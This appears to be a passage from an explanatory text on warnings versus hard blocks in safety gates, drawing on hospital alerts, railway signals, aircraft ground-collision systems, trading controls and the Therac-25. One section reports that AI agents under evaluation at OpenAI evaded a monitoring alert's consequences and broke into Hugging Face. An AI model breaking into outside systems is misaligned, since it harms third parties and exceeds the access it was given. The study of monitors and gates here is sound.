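A layer-of-protection analysis compares an alarm with a trip using estimated probabilities, but in a few fields people have tried both a warning and a block against the same hazard. Some of these comparisons are randomised trials. Others compare one period with an earlier one, and other things also changed between the two.

### Warfarin and an antibiotic

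Patients who take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, are much more likely to bleed if they also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. In 2006, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues began a trial of a stronger safeguard against this combination, with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians in the control group got the usual safeguard, a pharmacist's intervention. For the others, the ordering software blocked the second drug unless they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The researchers called this gate with an override a "nearly hard stop".

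In the trial, an alert counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The success rate was 57.2% in the blocked group (111 of 194 alerts) and 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148). At the rate seen with the usual safeguard, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block prevented roughly 85 more.

But four patients in the blocked group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that giving the control group only the usual safeguard would be unethical.

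The trial measured orders, not bleeding, so it is hard to say whether the block did more good than harm. If one in ten of the 85 extra orders would have caused a serious bleed, the block prevented eight or nine bleeds and caused four delays. If it was one in 100, the block may have prevented one bleed or none. Some of the orders were also correct. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, and some of them, such as certain HIV patients, needed both.

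### Making a warning harder to ignore

A hospital might avoid such delays by strengthening the warning instead of blocking the order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians and another risky combination, warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group saw a standard alert that required no response, and the other had to respond before continuing. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the standard alerts and 25% of the stronger ones. The trial found no sign that the stronger alert worked better, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit.

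The 57% and the 25% are hard to compare directly, even though the two trials began in the same month. The trials involved different drugs, and clinicians may have considered the painkillers less dangerous. The control groups also had different safeguards.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, made a cleaner comparison by testing both approaches in one trial. A doctor who has just been looking at one patient's record may order a drug for the wrong person. Using hospital data, the researchers estimated that this had happened 5,246 times in four hospitals in 2009. They then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups:

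- The control group ordered as usual.
- A second group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them, as Columbia University's *Our Impact* explains.
- A third group could not open the order screen until they had typed in the patient's initials, gender and age.

The click reduced the odds of an apparent wrong-patient order by 16% and the typing by 40%. A click only confirms that the clinician has seen the message. Typing the details lets the software compare them with the record, so it can stop a clinician who has one patient in mind but another's record open. A clinician who copies the details from the screen will pass the check even with the wrong record open, which may be one reason why many errors remained.

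The researchers counted an error when someone cancelled an order and promptly placed it for another patient. In a check of 223 such events, 170 were wrong-patient orders. This method misses errors that the clinician never noticed. The typing also slows down every order. If it took five seconds per session, it would have taken about 1,250 hours of clinicians' time across all 901,776 ordering sessions in the trial.

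### Blocks on laboratory tests

Repeating a blood test too soon usually does little harm, but it costs money. To prevent duplicates, Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, tried an alert that doctors could dismiss without giving a reason, and a block that required them to phone the laboratory and justify the test if they still wanted it. Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing duplicate testing*, found the block effective in 92.3% of cases and the alert in 42.6%. The block saved $16.08 each time it appeared, compared with $3.52 for the alert. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* describes the block as still in use, with no electronic override.

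Hospitals have used similar blocks on tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Some people carry it without being ill, so if one of them has diarrhoea from a laxative, a positive test may lead to antibiotics they don't need.

Three hospital systems have reported what happened when they blocked such tests. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) covers a 652-bed hospital in New York State. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) covers UNC Medical Center in North Carolina, and *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) covers five hospitals in Michigan.

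| | Warning | Block | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No change in the infection ratio | No tests for patients on laxatives; the infection ratio fell | Staff training and, for six months of the warning phase, calls to doctors who ignored it |
| North Carolina | No effect | A specialist had to approve exceptions; total tests fell by 15.5% | Emails to doctors who avoided the specialist |
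| Michigan | Not part of the comparison | An infection-control doctor could override it; tests per patient-day fell by 28% | Staff training and the Covid-19 pandemic |

The New York result is the most striking, because the warning failed even when a doctor phoned colleagues who had ignored it. But the infection ratio is a poor measure of these blocks. It counts positive tests, so preventing tests can lower it even if just as many patients are ill. US hospitals can also lose money if their ratio is high, so they have a reason to prefer fewer tests.

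The outcomes of patients whose tests the hospital refused are more informative. At UNC, the specialist refused 20 requests. None of those patients later received treatment for *C. difficile*, and the only one who needed a test during the same stay tested negative. But with only 20 patients, the true share of missed infections could be as high as 14%.

The override was worth having in Michigan. Doctors obtained 289 overrides and carried out 248 of the tests. Twenty-six were positive, and all 26 patients received treatment. A block without an override would have delayed or missed those diagnoses, although some of the patients may only have been carriers. The hospitals found no harm from delayed tests, but they did not know how often the block had appeared, so nobody can calculate its false-block rate.

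### What the reviews of hospital alerts found

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on alerts that either prevent an action or require a third party to release it. The Philadelphia block was milder than these because clinicians could release their own orders. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, the review covered 32 articles, but only four studies compared a block directly with a warning that users could dismiss by giving a reason. The block did better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient, both worked better than no alert, with no difference between them.

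None of the four compared how often patients were harmed under a block and under a warning. The warfarin trial had the same gap, with no count of bleeds to compare with its four delays. Users' acceptance of blocks was poor in three of ten studies that examined their reactions. In one of these, doctors avoided a form for chemotherapy notes because they could not continue without filling in a certain field.

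A more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), found weaknesses in much of the research on prescribing alerts. Only two of its 13 randomised trials concealed the next assignment from the people enrolling participants. Only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes, so a fall in prescriptions after winter could be mistaken for the effect of an alert introduced in March.

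### Trains passing red signals

Britain's railways used a warning for decades before adding a block. The Automatic Warning System (AWS), which spread across the network from the 1950s, uses magnets between the rails shortly before each signal. A bell sounds in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn sounds if it is yellow or red. After the horn, the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds, and pressing it prevents the braking even when the signal is red.

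AWS therefore blocks a driver who has fainted, but only warns one who is awake and mistaken. The horn also sounds the same for yellow and red signals. On a busy line, a driver may pass one yellow after another and press the button each time, so pressing it becomes a habit.

At Purley in 1989, a driver who had cancelled the warnings passed a red signal and ran into another train, killing five people. At Ladbroke Grove in 1999, a driver cancelled the warning for a red signal that was hard to see and continued into the path of an express train, and 31 people died.

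After the accidents of the late 1980s, British Rail tested a system that supervises a train's speed continuously, but the government decided it would cost too much for the lives it would save. Engineers developed the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) instead. The regulations requiring it date from August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, and the railway finished installing it at the end of 2003.

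TPWS uses pairs of radio loops between the rails. One pair, at the signal, triggers the emergency brake if a train passes while the signal is red. Another pair, further back, triggers it if a train is approaching too fast to stop. In that pair, the first loop starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out. The timer on a passenger train runs for just under a second, so loops 17 metres apart stop any passenger train going faster than about 39 miles an hour. Unlike with AWS, the driver can't cancel the braking.

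Some trains still pass red signals, but the system is meant to stop them in the safety margin beyond the signal, before they reach another train. The number of red signals passed is therefore a poor measure of its effect. RSSB, the industry's safety body, estimates the risk of a collision instead, and put the fall since 2001 at about 90%.

The accident record supports this. From 1989 to 1999, at least seven collisions after a train passed a red signal killed at least 55 people on Britain's main lines. At that rate, there would have been about thirteen more fatal collisions between 2004 and 2023, but there were none. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. However, besides installing TPWS, the railway improved driver training, moved badly placed signals and replaced old carriages that crumpled easily in a crash, so nobody can say precisely how much each change contributed.

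Installing TPWS cost about half a billion pounds. It also causes some unnecessary emergency stops, for instance when a driver approaches the buffers at the end of a platform slightly too fast. A block on a train can only apply the brakes. Near Salisbury in 2021, a train with its emergency brakes already on slid past a red signal on slippery rails and hit another train.

### Aircraft flying into the ground

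Warnings have worked much better in airliners. Since the mid-1970s, US airlines have had to carry equipment that sounds a "pull up" warning when the aircraft is too close to the ground. Early versions measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. In 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Airlines then adopted a version that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, and such accidents became rare. Pilots train to respond to this warning immediately and seldom hear it on an ordinary flight, whereas doctors who dismiss alerts all day get used to ignoring them.

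A pilot can still disbelieve the warning. On a demonstration flight in Indonesia in 2012, the captain of a Sukhoi Superjet assumed that the terrain map was wrong and switched the warning off. The aircraft hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. Investigators found that the crew could have avoided the mountain if they had reacted within 24 seconds of the first warning.

Fighter pilots can also lose consciousness in a tight turn, which can drain the blood from the brain. Flying into the ground caused about a quarter of the US Air Force's F-16 losses and three-quarters of its F-16 pilot deaths. In 2014, the Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16. The system continuously predicts whether the aircraft could still clear the terrain. When it is almost too late to avoid a crash, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Like the trip on a fuel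 tank, it interrupts something already under way before it reaches the commit point.

During a training flight in 2016, a student in an F-16 passed out in a turn and went into a supersonic dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not hear the warning. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student woke up and landed safely.

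The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. This is strong evidence in a case like the student's, but a count of saves is not a controlled comparison. For each save, someone has to judge that the pilot would not have recovered alone, and the count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

A false block could be dangerous, because fighters often fly low on purpose and may have another aircraft just above them. The engineers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits to pull up until an attentive pilot would already have done so, and the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. An unconscious pilot can't press the switch, so the override doesn't weaken protection in the case where it matters most. But a disoriented pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is level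 can still cancel the manoeuvre.

Automatic control of an aircraft can cause accidents too. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor on each plane indicated that the nose was too high. The crews could not regain control in time, and 346 people died.

### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In the summer of 2012, it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new software reused the setting that had once switched this function on.

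From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of unwanted ones. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of some shares, sold about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made them behave like the faulty one.

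The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required a block. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, is clearly wrong in price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year.

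The SEC found that Knight had no final check comparing the orders it was about to send to the exchange with those its customers had placed. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any system that could stop orders. Staff relied on a screen that showed positions after the trades were made. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, so watching the screen more carefully would not have helped much. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, in the SEC's first case under the rule.

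In May 2022, a single order at Citigroup in London triggered both warnings and blocks. A trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. The system displayed 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. Blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in small pieces, and it sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million and criticised the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole order.

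A trading limit can also block a large order that a customer intended, and the price may have moved by the time somebody releases it. Rule 15c3-5 lets each firm choose its own thresholds, provided they are reasonable. A firm that worries about losing business may set its limit so high that it blocks only the most extreme mistakes.

### An alert during an AI evaluation

On 27 June 2026, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents that the company was evaluating. On-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

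Unlike Knight's emails, this alert reached people who looked into it. Judging fairly whether their decision was careless would require knowing what they could see at the time and how many similar alerts had been harmless. Nobody can know whether stopping the evaluation in June would have prevented the breach in July.

Pausing an evaluation uses computing time and delays the results, but an intrusion into another company's systems is much harder to undo. Because the consequences are so unequal, pausing is the better choice under the formula for setting a gate's threshold, even when the probability of serious harm is low. OpenAI could have set such an alert to pause the evaluation automatically until someone resumed it. The same staff might then have looked at the same evidence and resumed it within the hour. After 43% of the blocks in the Philadelphia trial, clinicians reordered the drug within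 ten minutes.

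## How gates are bypassed, overridden and left switched off

A block does better than a warning only while it works and actions still have to pass through it. People switch blocks off to save time, forget to switch them back on, remove them because they trust something newer, override them out of habit, or add exceptions until there is almost nothing left to check.

### Guards defeated to save time

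In 2004, Germany's statutory accident insurers tried to find out how often people defeat safeguards on industrial machines, such as the interlock on a press's guard. The metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms, too many to inspect, so *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) relied on estimates from people who knew such firms. The 940 respondents, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated that just under 37% of safeguards were defeated, according to the full report from the insurers' association, now called DGUV. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily.

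Faster work came up in 22% of answers about the reasons, time or performance pressure in 14%, and higher output in 7%. Respondents also thought that about a third of firms tolerated the practice.

Inspectors then examined 202 defeated safeguards in detail. Lüken and colleagues report that operators often couldn't see the work properly with the guard in place, and that some tasks, including maintenance, were impossible without defeating it. Operators also rated the danger significantly lower than inspectors did. According to DGUV, most of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, so old equipment was not the main problem.

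A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected estimates from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, including 10% where the safeguard was permanently defeated. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier survey's 37%, which was for safeguards in metalworking rather than machines in all industries. In wood and metal firms, the newer estimate was 39.6%, so the surveys provide no clear evidence of a decline there, although most respondents across all industries believed that the practice had declined. Neither survey counted defeated safeguards directly.

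Managers' attitudes seem to affect how often safeguards are defeated. Respondents whose superiors had tolerated a defeated safeguard estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by a defeated safeguard (36.8% against 17.9%). However, some may have learned that a superior knew about the safeguard only because an accident happened, which would exaggerate the difference in accidents.

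### A level switch left off after its test

The fuel tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005 had a gauge with alarms and a separate switch meant to close the inlet valves. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the investigation, explains why neither worked.

Technicians could test the switch without filling the tank by raising a lever, which simulated a full tank. Afterwards, they were supposed to return the lever to the horizontal position and secure it with a padlock. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a lower position in which the switch could not detect a high level. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it. After tests, they left the lever in the lower position or free to fall into it.

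The usual formula for a trip's probability of failure, λT/2, assumes that every test leaves the trip in working order. At Buncefield, the switch could pass a test and stop working as soon as the technician let go of the lever, so more frequent tests would not have fixed the problem.

At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December, the gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing into the tank. The supervisors relied on its three alarms to control the filling, but all three depended on the gauge reading, so none sounded. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours later. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

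The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor. The contractor never properly identified the cause. The supervisors did not use the site's defect log consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed.

Staff at the site had also become used to operating without the switch. They knew by early April 2004 that the tank's previous switch was broken, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had no such switch for at least nine months.

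### Interlocks removed because the software seemed reliable

The Therac-25 radiation machine treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times as strong as the electron mode did, because a filter absorbed much of the radiation. If the filter was not in place, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. For its successor, the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) gave software more responsibility for safety and did not duplicate all the older hardware protection (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 massively overdosed patients in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. One patient received an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 rads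 in one or two doses, when a typical dose was about 200.

The Therac-20's software had faults related to those in the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries, so nobody recognised the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents. This is unusually good evidence for keeping an old interlock, because similar faults hurt people only on the machine without it. It also shows why an interlock can seem unnecessary, since a company may attribute the good safety record to the software if nobody records how often the interlock stops a fault.

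AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. In 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. Leveson and Turner describe two hardware protections that AECL then had to add. One checked the position of the turntable that carried the filter, and the other stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

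A company takes a risk if it removes a fixed payment limit because its new AI approver performs well in tests. The limit takes little effort to keep and still works if the approver makes a mistake that nobody tested for.

### Errors overridden by pressing one key

The Therac-25 stopped when it detected certain faults, but operators could often continue by pressing "P" for "proceed". Leveson and Turner note that operators could do this up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her training had also given her the impression that an overdose was virtually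 impossible.

At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as was standard practice, and it stopped again. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment, and a hospital technician found nothing wrong with it. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

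The operator's habit was only partly to blame, because the display indicated that the patient had received nothing. Reading the message more carefully would have made another attempt seem more reasonable. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option to press "P". AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three, which still left patients exposed because a dangerous fault can cause harm on the first retry.

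### Exceptions that leave little to check

A gate can appear to be on while its exceptions let nearly everything through. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a permission prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives, Anthropic considers allowing one essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

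If both percentages refer to all active users, as their sum suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had approved almost anything the agent could do. Most of these users probably did not mean to turn the gate off. A developer who is tired of approving harmless Python scripts may see a rule that allows Python as a narrow exception for one program.

Other users turned the checks off openly. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

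These figures describe how people used the product before auto mode became the default. They don't show how many sessions ended in harm, and some developers may have skipped the checks in an isolated environment where mistakes would do little damage. Any estimate of how well the permission prompts worked still has to include the sessions in which no prompt appeared. If a gate stops 14% of dangerous commands when it is on, but is off for a quarter of them, it stops about 10% overall.

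### Why bypassing a gate seems worthwhile

Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer switches the payment gate off for one busy afternoon, during which 400 payments are made. At the error rates from the earlier example, the gate would have wrongly refused about two honest payments and stopped 0.36 frauds on average. There is therefore a 70% chance that switching it off lets no additional fraud through.

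The clerk avoids two complaints and sees no harm on most such afternoons. If a fraud goes through, the company may not discover it until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later. On average, the company saves $100 by avoiding false blocks and loses $3,600 to fraud. The clerk notices only the saving and is likely to do the same on the next busy day.

Lüken and colleagues describe the same pattern on machines, where defeating a safeguard speeds up the work and often nothing bad happens to the person who does it. Coworkers then learn that it is normal. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* describes a small British study of computer-controlled machine tools in which operators, supervisors and managers generally considered defeating the interlocks normal.

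Production pressure adds to this. The amount of fuel passing through the Buncefield site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and some supervisors worked 84 hours in seven days, including overtime. Staff also gave priority to two pipelines because they feared the company would have to pay a penalty for slowing or stopping them. But pressure is only part of the explanation. According to the Competent Authority, the judge who sentenced the companies said the failings had more to do with slackness, inefficiency and complacency than with cost-cutting.

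### Removing the reason for a bypass

If people defeat a safeguard because they can't do their work with it, punishing them doesn't solve the problem. In DGUV's newer survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as one of the tasks for which people most often defeated safeguards, and about half named setup or repair. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) recommends paying more attention to users' needs, so that they have less incentive to defeat the safeguard. For example, a manufacturer could add a safe setup mode with good visibility and slow movement.

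A company can discourage staff from bypassing a payment gate by reducing false blocks. If most refusals concern one supplier that changes its invoice format every month, the company can correct the rule for that supplier instead of expecting clerks to tolerate the blocks. According to a customer story from Anthropic, the vendor of Claude Code, the software company Gusto adopted the product's auto mode to end the permission fatigue that was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. The story doesn't show how much bypassing declined.

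Design can make some mistakes impossible. After Buncefield, the manufacturer of the level switch added a pin that stops the lever from moving below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on a technician remembering the padlock or knowing what it is for.

### Controlling the bypasses that remain

A company sometimes has to switch a gate off, for instance to repair it. The Competent Authority says managers should record and review what happens whenever staff have to work outside normal limits. Five controls would address most of the failures above.

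| Control | For the payment gate | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | Whoever requests the bypass states why | Buncefield had no guidance on when supervisors could fill a tank past its alarm levels |
| A second person | Someone outside the payments team must agree | Every employee in the Buncefield control room could change the alarm settings, though this probably played no part in the accident |
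| An expiry | The gate switches itself back on at six o'clock | An estimated 10% of machines in the newer German survey had a permanently defeated safeguard |
| A compensating measure | Payments above $1,000 wait until the gate is back | Buncefield used a tank for almost three months with a switch that staff knew was broken |
| A count reported upwards | The finance director receives the number and length of bypasses each week | The operations manager at Buncefield did not know how often the gauge had failed |

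The second person, who reviews the bypass, must be free to disagree. In the newer German survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. A supervisor with the same production target as the operator may approve the bypass, so the reviewer should be someone who gains nothing from faster work.

A gate that has been switched off should come back on automatically after a set time, so that nobody has to remember to restore it. Exceptions should expire too. If a developer's permission to run an interpreter lapsed at the end of the day, it could not become permanent unnoticed. Auto mode has a similar effect because it ignores such broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Administrators can also set the mode in which all of the organisation's sessions start, but they would still need to know how many sessions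 later leave it.

The count should come from the system itself, because people under pressure don't reliably fill in logs. A monitor can check the gate by comparing two measurements that should change together. At Buncefield, the gauge showed a constant level while fuel was flowing in. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data did not match. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that the installed system could already compare a tank's actual movement with the one the operator had entered, but apparently nobody had set this up correctly for the tank that night.

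The monitor can check the manufacturer's bank statement against the gate's approvals in the same way. If payments continue after the gate's decisions stop, the monitor can alert someone who isn't responsible for the gate, or suspend the pipeline's access to the bank.

A monitor should also track how broad exceptions are, because a gate that approves every payment under one broad rule still makes the usual number of decisions. The share of payments that an exception approved without further checks would reveal this, as would a sudden fall in refusals.

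### Should there be an emergency override?

In DGUV's newer survey, 81.4% of respondents said that nobody should tolerate defeating a safeguard. The Therac-25 supports a strict view, because its operators came to press the "proceed" key routinely. Fraudsters could also exploit an emergency override by phoning a clerk, claiming to be the finance director and saying that the factory will stop unless a payment goes out today.

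But a gate with no override is safe only if refusing never does harm or the rule is never wrong. In the Michigan hospitals, 26 of the tests that doctors carried out after overriding a block came back positive. Without an official override, staff in an emergency may also bypass the gate and leave no record.

The FDA faced this choice in February 1987. It asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, but allowed the company to tell them that an individual patient's need might outweigh the risk, provided they used extreme caution and followed the safety procedures strictly. This exception was much narrower than the "proceed" key because someone had to weigh each patient's need against the risk. But caution could not make up for the missing interlock, since the machine could display a low dose during an overdose. The exception therefore made sense only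 for patients who would suffer serious harm without treatment.

The earlier payments example shows roughly when an override is worthwhile. The gate refused about 500 honest payments and 90 frauds. If staff released all of them as emergencies, the frauds would cost $10,000 each, or $900,000 in total, so the override would be justified only if waiting cost more than $1,800 per honest payment. If a phone call to the supplier's known number exposed four out of five frauds before release, that threshold would fall to $360. Paying an invoice late usually costs less than that, but a stopped production line can easily cost more.

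These figures are based on the assumption that emergency payments are as likely to be fraudulent as other refused payments. Fraudsters often claim urgency, so the true thresholds are probably higher. The manufacturer should therefore keep the phone call even in an emergency, and let the override release one specific payment instead of switching off the gate. Someone else should review each override the next day.

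Whether a gate should have an override depends mainly on what harm a refusal can cause. A hospital needs one for drug orders, because a patient may be harmed before the usual approver answers. A press that won't run with its guard open doesn't need one, because keeping it stopped only interrupts production. Rescuers may have to move the press to free a trapped worker, but they need a separate control for this that doesn't restart normal operation with the guard open.

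## Specifying and testing a gate

Before building a gate, a team should write down several decisions, including whether the gate will have an override. Without a written specification, nobody can tell whether a released payment was a mistake, and testers have nothing to compare the gate's behaviour with.

### Seven things to write down

A specification has to state which actions the gate covers, the condition for release, who or what decides, how long a decision may take, what happens if no answer comes, who may override a refusal, and what the gate records. The example below is for the manufacturer's invoice pipeline and uses invented limits.

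| Item | Invoice pipeline |
|---|---|
| Actions covered | Every payment order to the company's bank, whoever proposes it. Drafts, ledger entries and requests to cancel a payment are not covered. |
| Condition for release | The payee's account has been registered for at least 30 days, the supplier's total for the day stays within $50,000, and the fraud model's estimate is below 0.25%. If only the estimate is too high, but no more than 1.5%, the gate holds the payment. It refuses all others. |
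| Approver | Fixed rules and the fraud model. A clerk decides on held payments after phoning the supplier on the number in the contract. |
| Time limit | Ten seconds for the rules and the model. The clerk has until 4:45 p.m., after which the payment waits for the next day's run. An approval expires at 6 p.m. |
| Answer on failure | The payment stays on hold and an alarm goes to the engineer on call. A missing registration date counts as a new account. |
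| Override | The finance director or a named deputy, for one payment at a time, with a reason and a phone call to the supplier. An auditor reviews it the next day. |
| Record | The exact payment, the version of the rules, the data they used, the answer, who gave it and how long it took, any override, and the bank's response. |

Writing out the rules reveals some problems before anyone builds the gate. Here, the daily limit always blocks a single $60,000 invoice, so it can be paid only through an override. If such invoices are common, the finance director will soon override the gate out of habit, as the Therac-25's operators did. The manufacturer should instead set a higher limit for the suppliers that send them.

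Kubernetes administrators can write much of a specification as a few lines of configuration, which the API server evaluates without calling a webhook. An example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* limits a program to five running copies. Its fields list the actions covered, state the condition, and set the answer if the condition produces an error. Administrators can also write the refusal message and add details to the audit log. The policy takes effect only when a separate object, called a binding, sets where it applies and whether a violation leads to a refusal, a warning or only a log entry.

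The limit can come from another object, so that one rule allows three copies in a test environment and 100 elsewhere. The binding then needs a setting for what happens if that object is missing. If this is set to "Deny", the outcome depends on the policy's general setting for errors. If that setting is "Ignore", the gate fails open and the request goes ahead. Mistakes like this are easy to overlook when reading a configuration, but a tester can easily find them by deleting the object and submitting a request.

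### Record-only mode

A company can test a new rule on live payments before using it to refuse any. In record-only mode, the gate acts as a monitor. It checks every payment and logs the ones it would have refused, but lets them all through until someone switches it to refusing payments.

SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts what each program may access, blocks any access its rules don't permit when it is in enforcing mode. In permissive mode it allows the access but logs the violation, so administrators can test the rules without disrupting programs. For computers on which SELinux was previously disabled, Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* recommends starting in permissive mode, resolving the logged denials, and switching to enforcing mode once there are none.

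Gatekeeper, an Open Policy Agent tool that enforces policies in Kubernetes, lets administrators choose how to handle violations of each rule. According to Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations*, the default setting, "deny", refuses requests that violate the rule, while "dryrun" only records the violations and "warn" also shows the requester why the request would have been refused.

Record-only mode is a good way to measure false blocks. Suppose the manufacturer runs its fraud detector this way on 10,000 payments, with the error rates from the earlier example. The log will contain about 59 payments, and a clerk who investigates them will find about 50 to be honest. The estimated false-block rate is therefore 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 0.7%. The clerk can also see which suppliers the rule would have blocked most often and correct the rule before anyone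 complains.

But the other nine payments were frauds, and the company paid them. At $10,000 each, the trial costs up to $90,000, so it should be no longer than necessary. Running the rule on old payments first can shorten it. Kubernetes has a similar check for its built-in security rules. *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* describes a dry run that shows how a stricter policy would treat programs already running, without changing the policy.

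The company can also keep an old rule in force while it tests a stricter one. The controller in Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* can enforce one security level while logging violations of another. The manufacturer could likewise keep refusing accounts less than 30 days old while recording what a 60-day rule would have refused.

#### What the log leaves out

Record-only mode is much worse at measuring misses, because the log doesn't contain the one fraud in ten that the detector overlooks.

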